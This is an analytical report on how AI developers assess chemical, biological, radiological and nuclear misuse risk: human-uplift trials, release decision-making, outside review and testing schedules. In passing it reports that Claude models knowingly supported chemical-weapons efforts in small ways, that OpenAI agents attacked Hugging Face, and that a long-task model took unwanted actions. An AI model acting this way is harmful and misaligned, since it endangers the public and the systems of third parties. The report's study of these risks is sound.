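The tasks represented steps in making a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a substitute for anything dangerous. After a basic exercise in measuring liquids, participants had to grow cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus. They also had a separate measurement task. They received only safety training and had to work out for themselves which materials to use. The model group could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off, so the result can't be explained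 by classifiers blocking answers. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

Hong and colleagues' main measure of success, registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks: growing the cells, assembling the DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6 per cent). The people with models were 0.79 times as likely to succeed, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial is compatible with models halving the chance of success, making no difference or doubling it.

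The numbers were so small because the work was harder than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them, and outside experts and forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 per cent. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Hong and colleagues then combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to a language model made a person 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this sort, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The probability that the effect was positive was about 86 per cent. Multiplying 1.42 by itself for every step in a project would be wrong. For the three core tasks together, the same method gave 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

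This estimate is more informative than the count of nine successes, but less reliable. The researchers chose the method after seeing how few people had finished, and the estimate for the core tasks is positive only because the method also uses results from tasks on which the model group did better. The estimate suggests a modest benefit and makes a very large average benefit unlikely, at least for these tasks and models.

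People with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked. They succeeded more often at growing cells (69 per cent against 55 per cent), but the difference just missed statistical significance. It was significant among people who attended nearly all the sessions, but that comparison excludes those who dropped out. The model group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

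DNA assembly was the exception, and participants' conversations with the models partly explain why. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for DNA assembly they often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials, errors a novice had little chance of spotting. People who used models more heavily were no more successful at growing cells. In the model group, 40 per cent never uploaded an image to the model. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

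A real project would be harder than the trial in some ways, because participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the separate tasks into one process. But a determined attacker would not have to stop after eight weeks, could practise outside fixed hours, and might use specialised tools. Newer models were also available by the time the results came out in February 2026. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR, says it is not yet clear whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the real effect. He also reports that the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. That seems reasonable, but some sceptics wrongly treat the result as proof that models don't help.

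Zhang and colleagues and Hong and colleagues studied models from roughly the same period, so newer technology doesn't explain why only Zhang and colleagues found a large effect. The most likely reason is that the studies tested different kinds of work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, describes the evidence as mixed and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work. A model can answer a question directly, but it cannot physically carry out an experiment. The gap between the two results may be smaller than it appears, though, because their intervals overlap. The top of Hong and colleagues' interval for the core tasks corresponds to an odds ratio of about 3, which is above the bottom of Zhang and colleagues' interval.

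Even a reliable uplift figure would not directly give the size of the risk. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a future version of the trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double. They evidently expected other obstacles, or other causes of outbreaks, to affect that likelihood too.

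### Skilled teams and newer models

Both trials studied novices. Much less public evidence exists about whether models help people who already have scientific training, although this is what matters for CB-2 and for OpenAI's Critical level. According to METR, this is partly because teams of experts are harder to recruit, success at new research is harder to define than success at an established procedure, and the work needs closer supervision, since the results could be dangerous. The public depends heavily on what developers report about their own models.

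In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet give uplift to well-resourced groups trying to make new chemical or biological weapons. It rated the risk as low, with "substantial uncertainty". It then tested Mythos Preview, a more capable model, with PhD-level biologists who had no weapons expertise. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the findings, reports that no participant produced a plan that expert graders considered both greatly improved by the model and credible to carry out. The model tended to propose complicated approaches over practical ones and did not reliably identify which ideas would work.

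In June, Anthropic concluded that the next model, Mythos 5, had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It described the decision on CB-2 as "much less clear" than for earlier models, and said that without safeguards Mythos 5 could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". A company has little commercial reason to exaggerate the danger of its own product in this way. But the statement is about the model without its safeguards, rather than what an ordinary customer can get from it, and it does not mean that a novice could use the model to build a weapon.

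The statement is also relevant to Anthropic's decision two weeks earlier to rewrite CB-2. A model that significantly uplifts well-resourced groups would seem to at least come close to meeting the old wording, "significantly help". The new wording requires that a model be able to replace a rare specialist, and Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 could not.

Judgements like this can rest on very few people. In a review of the decision on a later version, Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR notes that most of the case depended on the model's failures in red teaming by experts and non-experts. Those exercises may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three assessing chemical weapons. Even with eight to ten people in each group, Anthropic's tests of Opus 4 had a wide margin of error. A panel of three leaves more room for one person's opinion to decide the result, although a small panel is understandable because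 specialists in such narrow fields are scarce.

Anthropic is more confident about what its less capable models can do for unskilled people. It thinks Claude Sonnet 5 gives limited help to people who could not otherwise develop these weapons, but it is uncertain how much the model might speed up the work of people who already have the expertise. A laboratory trial with trained scientists would address that uncertainty more directly than another test of novices.

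### Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons

Nearly all of this evidence is about biology. Gupta and colleagues list ten earlier studies with human participants, nine of which dealt only or mainly with biological weapons. The tenth, a 2024 Anthropic trial with 30 experts, covered all four kinds of weapon and found no significant uplift. Anthropic's February table of evidence on "chemical and biological" capabilities contains five kinds of test, all about biology.

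Anthropic focuses on biological weapons because it considers one that could start a pandemic a greater danger than a chemical weapon. It thinks a chemical attack would probably have to combine many smaller attacks to reach a catastrophic scale, which would give the authorities more chances to detect it. The company's policy gives no reason for leaving out radiological and nuclear weapons, but the *Risk Report* says the main obstacle to making them is getting the materials, so knowledge speeds up the work much less. Anthropic says it is working with the US Department of Energy on nuclear risks.

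In early 2026, Anthropic found that Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had knowingly supported efforts towards chemical weapons "in small ways" when operating a computer, as reported in Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). This finding shows that the models will give some help, but not that the help would have got anyone closer to a weapon than a search engine could.

The trial by Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, is unusual in giving separate results for all four kinds of weapon. Its 527 participants, most of whom had taken at least one relevant college course but had not completed a degree in the field, wrote attack plans in response to fictional scenarios. One group used only the internet, a second used a model from the start, and a third wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model on another day. Experts rated each plan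 for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success without knowing how it had been produced.

The paper is mainly a proposal for making such trials comparable. Before starting, researchers would define who counts as a non-expert, which weapons and stages are in scope, and how much improvement counts. Gupta and colleagues call uplift "material" if the model improves a rating by at least 10 per cent of its scale, the improvement is statistically significant, and this holds both for plans written from scratch and for revised ones. They also recorded how often experts judged the model's instruction to be at their own level.

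| Kind of weapon | Share rated expert-level or better | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No |
| Biological | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | No |

The chemical result is a reason for caution about knowledge tests, because good answers alone were evidently not enough to produce much better plans. Experts rated the model's instruction on chemical weapons as expert-level about as often as its instruction on radiological weapons, yet the chemical plans did not improve enough to count as material uplift.

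A numerical rule makes the decision easier to check than developers' current holistic judgements, although somebody still has to choose the numbers. The rule is also strict, because a model that improved plans written from scratch but not revised ones would be found to give "no material uplift". In the chemical trial, revision with the model improved some of the practical, non-scientific parts of the plans. But the study had no group that revised its plans without a model, so some of that improvement may have come from having more time.

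After the radiological result, Amazon retrained the model and updated its content filter. In a second test, the model no longer exceeded the limits. This is evidence that the protections reduced the help ordinary users could get, but it is weaker evidence of what somebody could get after bypassing them.

The finding may be compatible with Anthropic's decision to leave radiological weapons out of its analysis, although the two seem to conflict. Participants in the trial only had to describe how they would obtain radioactive material. A model can make that description more convincing without making the material any easier to get, and the experts could only estimate whether a plan would work. The nuclear exercise was even narrower, covering how to obtain and transport fissile material but not how to build a weapon, so the negative result does not show whether a model could help with the design.

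## Who does this work inside a developer, and who decides?

No test can yet settle whether a model would help someone build a weapon, so people have to judge each release on incomplete evidence. A developer needs specialists to gather and interpret that evidence, and someone with the authority to act on it even when the company has already planned a launch.

### The jobs in a standing programme

The work starts with threat modelling, which means working out who might misuse a model, for which weapon, and at what stage its help would matter. If a threat model is wrong, the company may spend months testing for an ability that doesn't matter. Threat modelling takes people with a background in weapons or public health, since an AI engineer is unlikely to know at which steps amateurs usually fail. Anthropic has recruited people with chemical-weapons expertise. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group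 reviews and approves the threat models.

Evaluation engineers turn the threat model into tests. They also have to elicit the AI model's full capabilities, because a model that refuses to answer or lacks the right tools will look less capable than it is. OpenAI's testers use a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds and connect it to the best supporting software available. They treat the result as a lower bound on the model's capabilities.

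Classifier teams keep working after release because users keep looking for ways past the filters. In its 2024 plans for ASL-3, Anthropic described staff repeatedly retraining the classifiers on newly discovered bypass methods, checking the new versions, and passing difficult cases to human reviewers.

Account investigators look at what people do with a model. Google DeepMind has a team that reviews suspicious activity across its models, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*, a Financial Times report from September 2026. Weapons work and medical research often need the same information, so an investigator may learn little from a single question and has to judge from the rest of the account's activity. OpenAI (2025) described similar teams in an update on its voluntary commitments before the Paris AI summit, saying that they monitor use, act against accounts that break the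 rules, and report what they learn to the people who build the safeguards.

Security staff protect the model weights. The measures Anthropic planned in 2024 included a rule that more than one person must authorise access to them, a programme to detect insider threats, and sweeps of its offices for surveillance equipment. These staff also protect the company's trade secrets, so it would be hard to work out how much of their cost to attribute to weapons risk.

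None of the three companies gives a headcount or budget for work on weapons risks in its framework, so a reorganisation is hard to interpret from outside. OpenAI has a head of preparedness, a post it has advertised publicly, and in May 2026 it listed the holder among the people who can propose changes to its governance framework. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If OpenAI had published staff numbers before and after July, outsiders could check whether the work had shrunk.

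### How a decision moves through Anthropic

Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic uses a Risk Report to judge whether its safeguards against known chemical and biological weapons are still good enough. The company's specialists assess the evidence and draft the report, which covers what the models can do, how well the safeguards work, how much risk remains and whether the benefits justify it. Colleagues then check the draft for weak methods and gaps in the analysis, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too.

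The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the draft with the internal comments and any outside comments. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. They don't have to send the report to the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust until they have approved it, and they must then include their decisions and the internal criticism.

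The Board and the Trust therefore normally learn of a decision after management has made it. Because they also receive the criticism, they can check whether management ignored a serious objection. This is a useful safeguard, but withholding permission is usually easier than reversing a decision that staff have begun to carry out.

The Board and the Trust must both approve the report when marginal risk plays a major role in the decision. This would apply if Anthropic concluded that AI companies together are creating a high level of risk, but that withdrawing its own models would achieve little because competitors' models are just as dangerous. The report must then compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with those of competitors, and describe what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The extra approval is a sensible check on the "risk creep" that the Frontier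 Model Forum warns about.

Anthropic does not specify who decides whether marginal risk plays a "major role". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could avoid needing approval by presenting the same decision as based mainly on strong safeguards and mentioning competitors only in support.

Timing creates another gap, because Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with each new model. If it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks. But the policy sets out steps involving the Board and the Trust for Risk Reports, with no equivalent for these separate analyses. Read literally, the policy would allow Anthropic to release a model based on a marginal-risk argument and ask the Board and the Trust to approve that argument months later.

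### How OpenAI and Google differ

At OpenAI, staff record the test results in a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from different parts of the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper research. For a model above a threshold, staff also prepare a Safeguards Report on how the harm could occur, which protections would prevent it, and how well they work. The group can then recommend release, request more tests, or call for stronger protections.

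The group only advises. The chief executive, or a designee, makes the final decision and can do so without the group taking part. OpenAI specifies that the group cannot "filibuster". The same leadership appoints the members for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who has the last word within the group. This arrangement allows quick decisions and makes it clear who is responsible, but a member who often recommends delay needs the people being delayed to agree to a reappointment. OpenAI also tells the group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

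The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's Board can review decisions and demand reports, and the Board can reverse a decision or order a different course. For models offered in the European Union, the board of OpenAI Ireland also oversees the risks, according to OpenAI's governance framework.

Google says much less about who decides. If a model has reached one of Google's capability levels for misuse, the company may release it externally only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. Google says it has clearly defined responsibilities and its legal, compliance and safety reviews include ways to escalate a problem, but it names no committee or executive. An outsider cannot tell who sits on the deciding body, who appoints them, or whether they are also responsible for the product's commercial success.

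| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who prepares the case | Internal specialists | Staff who test the model and its safeguards | Internal experts, with outsiders as needed |
| Who reviews it | Colleagues, and usually trusted outsiders | Safety Advisory Group | An unnamed governance function |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a designated person | The same governance function |
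| Role of the board | Learns of the decision afterwards; must approve, with the Trust, when marginal risk plays a major role | Can reverse a decision | None stated for individual releases |

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' published frameworks against standards taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On governance, Anthropic scored 49 per cent, G42 38 per cent, OpenAI 35 per cent and Google DeepMind 12 per cent. The median across all twelve companies was 20 per cent. Only Anthropic described a dedicated risk officer in detail, and only G42 had set up a formal risk committee of managers. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every point would have scored 75 per cent, so a lack of workable examples can't explain the low scores.

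The scores measure what companies had written down by 2025, and both Google and Anthropic have revised their policies since. Google may also have a strict internal process that it doesn't publish, but the public couldn't tell whether the company followed it.

### Who can stop a launch against the chief executive's wish?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer can probably block a decision by refusing to sign, although this power was not in the 2023 policy. Anthropic now makes the officer responsible for approving "relevant" development and release decisions, and for deciding on Risk Reports jointly with the chief executive. The natural reading is that both have to agree.

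The strength of this power depends on what happens if the two disagree and on who appoints and dismisses the officer, but Anthropic does not explain either. If the chief executive can replace the officer, a refusal may only delay the launch until someone more agreeable takes the job. The officer also interprets the policy and oversees the resources for carrying it out. An officer could gain influence through these duties with the Board's support, but might find them hard to exercise without it.

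OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group cannot overrule the chief executive, so only the Board could. The Board can do this only if it hears about the problem in time and is willing to act against the chief executive. It is impossible to tell from Google's framework whether anyone there could overrule its chief executive. Stelling and colleagues found that developers across the industry are similarly unclear about vetoes.

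OpenAI says it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. It also paused some of its training in 2026. Both decisions followed worries about keeping models under control rather than about CBRN weapons. They show that OpenAI's management is willing to accept a delay, but not that anyone else could have forced one if management had wanted to go ahead.

### Reporting a broken rule

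Employees can help hold a chief executive to the policy if they can report breaches safely. Anthropic's staff can report a possible breach anonymously or under their own name, and they can choose who receives the report. The options include the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a Board member. Version 3.4 of the policy has no such rule for complaints about the chief executive.

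Anthropic promises to investigate each report and protect the person who made it from retaliation. It gives the Board a quarterly update on all reports, including unfounded ones, and must promptly tell the Board about any confirmed breach that creates a material safety risk. Anthropic may tell the public about such a breach but doesn't have to. It has promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. In March 2026, Anthropic published a revised reporting procedure that lets staff ask informally whether something might be a breach.

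OpenAI also lets any employee raise concerns about a violation and commits to investigating them. Employees can ask for a summary of a model's test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, with limits on very sensitive material. An employee who had seen neither would struggle to notice if leadership ignored the group's advice.

Reporting works best for breaches that a colleague can easily recognise. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that it had completed one round of tests three days late and had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that these and two other lapses posed minimal risk. Staff would find it much harder to report the company for relying on weak evidence that a model cannot replace a weapons specialist, because no rule sets how strong the evidence must be. The yearly outside check that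 Anthropic commissions has the same limitation, because it covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether it reached the right conclusion.

### Expertise that cannot circulate

Few people understand these weapons, and those who do can't freely share what they know. A threat modeller may not be able to tell an evaluation engineer exactly why a question is dangerous, so the engineer has to build a test for something they only partly understand. Classifier teams have a similar problem, because they need examples of what to block, and a good collection of those examples would itself be useful to an attacker.

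Much of the knowledge about nuclear weapons is also classified, which is one of OpenAI's reasons for not setting a nuclear threshold. Anthropic has worked around this by developing a classifier with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. The classifier is meant to separate worrying questions about weapons from ordinary ones about topics such as nuclear power.

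The agency's experts can say which questions are worrying without giving the classified reasons, and Anthropic knows how to build a classifier and how people use its models. But Anthropic has to take part of the agency's judgement on trust, and independent researchers cannot check that part either. The approach would also be harder to copy for biology, where much of the relevant knowledge is in published research and no single agency controls it.

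Secrecy also reduces the number of colleagues who can criticise a decision. Until July 2026, Anthropic had to share complete Risk Reports with all staff who had regular clearance. It now has to share the complete reports with at least 200 employees, and other staff with regular clearance see a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic's reason is that some information may be important to the assessment but too sensitive to share across a growing company. Two hundred readers can still catch a bad argument, but few of them are likely to know enough about a subject like chemical weapons to judge whether the science is right.

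The public sees even less, because Anthropic can remove material from what it publishes for legal reasons, or to protect its intellectual property, public safety or someone's privacy. It has to disclose each redaction and tries to give a brief reason. Readers therefore know that something is missing but, unlike an independent reviewer with the full text, cannot tell whether it would have revealed a dangerous detail or a weak piece of evidence.

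### Outside testers and reviewers

Developers already bring in outsiders to test their models. The Irish Times names SecureBio and Red Queen Bio as examples of the specialist firms developers often use for biology. These firms provide scarce expertise and a second opinion, but they face the same limits on evidence as the developers. Testing can also create a risk when contractors have access to models without safeguards.

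The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also test frontier models. As government bodies, they may be able to consult people with security clearance, which is especially useful when testing for nuclear weapons risks. But none of the three companies' frameworks gives either institute the power to block a release.

Companies largely decide for themselves when to involve outsiders. OpenAI will have third parties test a model's dangerous abilities if it thinks the model needs deeper testing and a suitable tester is available. Its Safety Advisory Group may ask for an independent expert opinion but doesn't have to. Of the twelve companies Stelling and colleagues reviewed, only OpenAI and G42 described any outside check on whether their safeguards against misuse were good enough, and both left it optional. None promised to let outside evaluators report their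 findings without interference, so a tester who finds a serious problem may be unable to make it public.

In November 2026, OpenAI announced that staff from four outside research organisations would become "embedded assessors". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of this. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages.

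If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts assessors from Apollo Research, one of the four organisations, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Altman made his promise after OpenAI's autonomous agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, not because of weapons misuse. But such restrictions would matter for weapons work too, because the person who ran a test is often the one who knows its weaknesses.

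Testing a model is also different from reviewing the developer's whole argument that the model is safe. METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, but the review covered the automation of AI research. MCNAIR has examined the later decision on Mythos 5.1 and criticised the decision for relying on so few experts. No independent reviewer appears to have published an assessment of a Risk Report's weapons sections based on the full text.

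Anthropic's rules help explain this. The company must commission an outside review only if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the redactions hide information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. Crossing CB-1 or CB-2 does not by itself trigger a review, even though outside review would be especially useful for the weapons sections, which are likely to contain details the company cannot publish. When a review is required, at least one outsider must see each section, including those on weapons. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review of all or part of a report, whether or not the model has crossed a threshold.

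Reviewers would have more freedom than the outside evaluators in the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues studied. They would have to protect confidential information, but could otherwise publish what they liked, including criticism of Anthropic. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people doing the work may have a financial interest in the company, and the Trust must approve the choice of reviewer. Anthropic also wants to avoid reviewers whose success depends entirely on working for AI developers. That is sensible, but it may leave few candidates in biosecurity, where specialists are scarce and some of the best-informed firms test models for those developers.

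Even a critical review would probably come too late to stop a launch. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve the report before it goes to the Board and the Trust. Reviewers receive it within a week of that submission, and Anthropic then asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Anthropic says it will try to have future reviews finished before the Board and the Trust consider a report, and that it may later require this.

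## How often are models tested, and do the tests keep pace?

A test result describes one version of a model, used with the tools its testers had at the time, so a developer needs a rule for when to test again. It can test on fixed dates, after a set increase in the computing power used for training, before each release, after a warning score on a simpler test, or before its own staff start using a model.

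Outsiders can easily check whether a company kept to a fixed testing schedule, but in three months the company may develop a much stronger model or none at all. Computing power follows a model's development more closely. Anthropic used to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which its 2025 policy measured by a model's performance. OpenAI at first planned smaller steps, promising in 2023 to evaluate its frontier models at every doubling of effective compute during training, according to the blogger thezvi in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*.

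The interval between tests matters most late in a training run. Suppose a run uses 64 units of effective compute at a steady rate. If a company tests the model at every doubling, its last two tests come at 32 and 64 units. If it tests at every fourfold increase, they come at 16 and 64, so the last three-quarters of the run passes with no test until the end.

Neither company's current framework contains such a rule. OpenAI said in 2025 that advances in reasoning let it add abilities with less training, so it was releasing better models more often. A rule based on computing power can miss these gains. Anthropic planned to measure effective compute during pretraining, the first stage of training, so it needed a separate rule for later improvements.

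### Anthropic's calendar

Besides its rule on computing power, Anthropic's 2023 policy set a three-month deadline for retesting and a sixfold safety margin. A model that had only just passed could therefore grow fourfold before the next test and still have a 1.5-fold margin. Better prompting or new tools could use up that margin without any further training.

In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of tests three days late. It said the delay gave its teams time to improve elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full abilities. It lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six so that teams would not have to rush. It had also found that the three-month schedule made teams put frequent tests ahead of thorough ones and better methods.

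Missing the deadline by three days hardly matters, but doubling the interval between tests does, because at Amodei's estimate of eightfold growth a year, available computing power grows about 1.7 times in three months and 2.8 times in six. Anthropic dropped the sixfold margin in the same revision because it could not confidently predict how large a margin it needed. A critic could fairly point out that the company missed a deadline and then relaxed it. But its explanation is plausible, because the same review found that some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, and testing on time is of little use if the test underestimates the model.

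By 2025, Anthropic was carrying out a full assessment whenever effective compute had grown fourfold since the last fully assessed model, or after six months of fine-tuning and other improvements. It counted those improvements in months because it had no way to measure their effect. The Responsible Scaling Officer could also order an assessment early. Testers had to forecast how much the results might improve before the next round, and the company aimed to reach a decision within about a month. Improvements could therefore build up for about seven months before the company took them into account in a decision.

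Since February 2026, Anthropic's fixed schedule has applied to publishing reports instead of testing models. The company must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly available models and the evidence on what each can do. Since July, a report may describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication, which the company says makes it easier to be thorough without adding last-minute changes. The information in one report could therefore be seven months old by the time the next is due.

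Anthropic must publish a separate analysis of each new model that is significantly more capable, which fills part of this gap if the company recognises the increase in capability. It might not do so for a model that had become much better at virology but only slightly better at everything else.

### Releases as the trigger at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI mainly ties its tests to releases. Its framework covers every frontier model it plans to release, and smaller updates that turn out to be unexpectedly capable. It also covers existing models when a change in how they are used makes earlier findings unreliable, for example because the company releases the weights or lets customers fine-tune the model. This rule is useful because fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards. If OpenAI forecasts that a model could pose a severe risk even before its release, it also tests a version from partway through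 development.

Under European rules, OpenAI must also consider at least every six months whether to update its safety reports on its most capable models, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. It must revise a report if later training changes what the model can do or if new integrations increase the risk. The six-month review is weaker than a testing deadline, because a company could review a report and decide against new tests.

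Google sets no fixed interval for testing models. It carries out a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, although it may skip this for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. For later versions, it checks after each round of post-training whether the model has materially improved, using information such as its size, origin and scores on general benchmarks. It repeats the full assessment only if the improvement could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk.

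Google compares each version with the last one it fully assessed, which guards against missing gradual change. If five updates in a row each raise a score by 3 per cent, none looks important compared with the version before it, but together they raise the score by 16 per cent.

The weakness is that Google relies on general benchmarks. If Amodei is right that general progress does not show when a model will acquire a specific skill, a new version could gain a dangerous ability in biology without triggering a full assessment. Google can choose whether to run short versions of its weapons tests at this stage.

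| Possible trigger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Risk Report every three to six months | Reconsiders its European reports at least every six months | No fixed interval for model tests |
| Training compute | No longer a trigger | No longer a trigger | No set multiple |
| Public release | Separate analysis if the model is significantly more capable | Automated tests on every model the framework covers | Full assessment of a new frontier model; later versions only after a material gain |
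| Warning score | None stated | May lead to slower, deeper tests | Leads to closer analysis and a response plan |
| Use by staff | Deadline for misalignment and automated research, but not for weapons | Safety review before internal use | No full assessment required for misuse |

### Testing before staff use a model

A company may use a model internally for weeks or months before releasing it to the public. OpenAI's 2025 framework already covered important AI agents that only its staff would use. In November 2026, OpenAI described a system of safety reviews in which it evaluates both the model and its safeguards before internal use begins.

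Internal use can reveal faults that tests have missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited use of a model trained for long tasks exposed new kinds of failure, in which the model took unwanted actions. The company paused access and built new tests from what it had learned. Staff are much less likely to discover by accident that a model gives good advice on weapons, because few of them have any reason to ask, so internal use is a poor substitute for deliberate testing for weapons misuse.

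Anthropic and Google have narrower rules. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than earlier models. It has no similar deadline for chemical and biological weapons, so the public might not learn the results of any tests for those risks until the model's release. Google requires safeguards against misuse only for external releases, and considers background checks and access restrictions enough to deal with misuse by its own staff.

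Anthropic gave a reasonable argument for these limits when it narrowed its security rules in 2025. It said the danger at its lower weapons threshold came from large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards, which was more likely to happen through bypassing the safeguards than through theft. It also said few employees were in a position to steal the model.

This argument is weaker for CB-2, because a single well-resourced team with a stolen copy might be able to cause a catastrophe. A developer also needs to know what an internal model can do when deciding how closely to guard its weights, so it has good reason to test for weapons capabilities before anyone outside the company can use the model.

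### How a slow study falls behind

A careful study can quickly fall behind new models. Hong and colleagues did the laboratory work for their trial of 153 novices from June to August 2025 and published the results on 18 February 2026.

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Between the trial and its publication, the best score rose from 148.0 (OpenAI's o3-pro) to 155.9 (GPT-5.3 Codex). Newer models had clearly overtaken the ones in the trial by the time its finding of no significant benefit on its main measure was published.

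The 7.9-point increase does not show how much more the newer models would have helped a novice, because the index measures general ability. A model can improve at coding or mathematics without giving better advice on growing cells. The increase is a reason to be cautious about applying the old result to the newer models, but another trial might still have found a similar result.

Most of the delay came after the laboratory work. Nearly six months passed between the end of August and publication, about twice as long as the sessions took, so speeding up the analysis and writing would have helped more than shortening the experiment. A developer that sees early results can act on them before publication, but outside critics have to wait for the published paper.

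### Why quick tests become less useful

Automated tests avoid most of this delay, but models soon score near the maximum. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.91 out of 1 on one virology task, so a later model can improve by at most 0.09, even if it is much better at virology. Running and interpreting the test still takes time but gives the company little new information.

To replace such a test, specialists have to plan ahead. They need to write harder tasks, check the answers and find out how well human experts do, all before the next model arrives. Testing more often can leave a company with worse tests, because the staff who run tests are often the people who would otherwise improve them. Anthropic had this problem with its three-month schedule.

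Anthropic faced a similar problem when it became harder to rule out that a model had crossed the threshold for automating its AI research. It responded by promising a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. It published the report on Opus 4.6 in February 2026, although it had concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. A company could likewise analyse biological risk in detail once a model is clearly more capable than its predecessors, without waiting for a test to show that it is dangerous.

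Weak elicitation causes the opposite error: it makes a model look less capable than it is. Some of Anthropic's tests in 2024 lacked chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model works through a problem before answering, or "best-of-N" sampling, in which testers collect several answers and keep the best. Extra attempts can make a large difference. A model that solves a problem in 20 per cent of attempts has an 89 per cent chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. The higher figure applies only to people who can recognise the correct answer. Novices often can't, so it matters more for experts and anyone else who can easily check the answer.

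Drawing out a model's full abilities, known as elicitation, takes time. Anthropic's 2025 policy required testers to use a version of the model without safety training that might hide an ability, and to consider the tools, fine-tuning and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could use. It also accounted for the possibility that someone might steal the model and improve it in the months after the test. OpenAI watches for new elicitation techniques and reassesses its tests when necessary. An unchanged model may therefore need another test, because a new technique can reveal abilities that the earlier test missed.

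Launch dates add to the pressure on testers. If testing takes about a month and a quarterly deadline falls two weeks before a launch, the same few specialists have to run the quarterly and pre-launch tests at the same time. Tying tests to releases avoids duplicate work, but testers then always deliver their findings when the company most wants to launch. OpenAI now says that its additional safety requirements slow down its releases, which suggests that it sometimes delays a launch to meet them.

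Outside testers need time too. According to OpenAI's entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, more than 100 people tested GPT-4o in 2024, with access to various versions for several months before release. Deloitte's specialists spent three days testing whether Claude Opus 4 could help with biological weapons. OpenAI's testers covered many subjects and 45 languages, so the difference in time doesn't show that one company was more careful. A drawback of long access is that faults in an early version may disappear before release and new abilities may appear. Anthropic's current policy sets no minimum period for outsiders to test a model before release.

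Security precautions can also delay tests. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI kept a significant number of research tasks on hold until they met stricter security rules. Some training and evaluation of its Astra model could continue, and safety and alignment work had priority in moving to the new systems. After another incident on 20 September, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. These precautions were sensible, but they could cause a company to miss a strict testing deadline. A good testing schedule would allow such a pause as long as the company didn't train or release the model in the meantime.

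### Quick tests on every model, slow studies on a few

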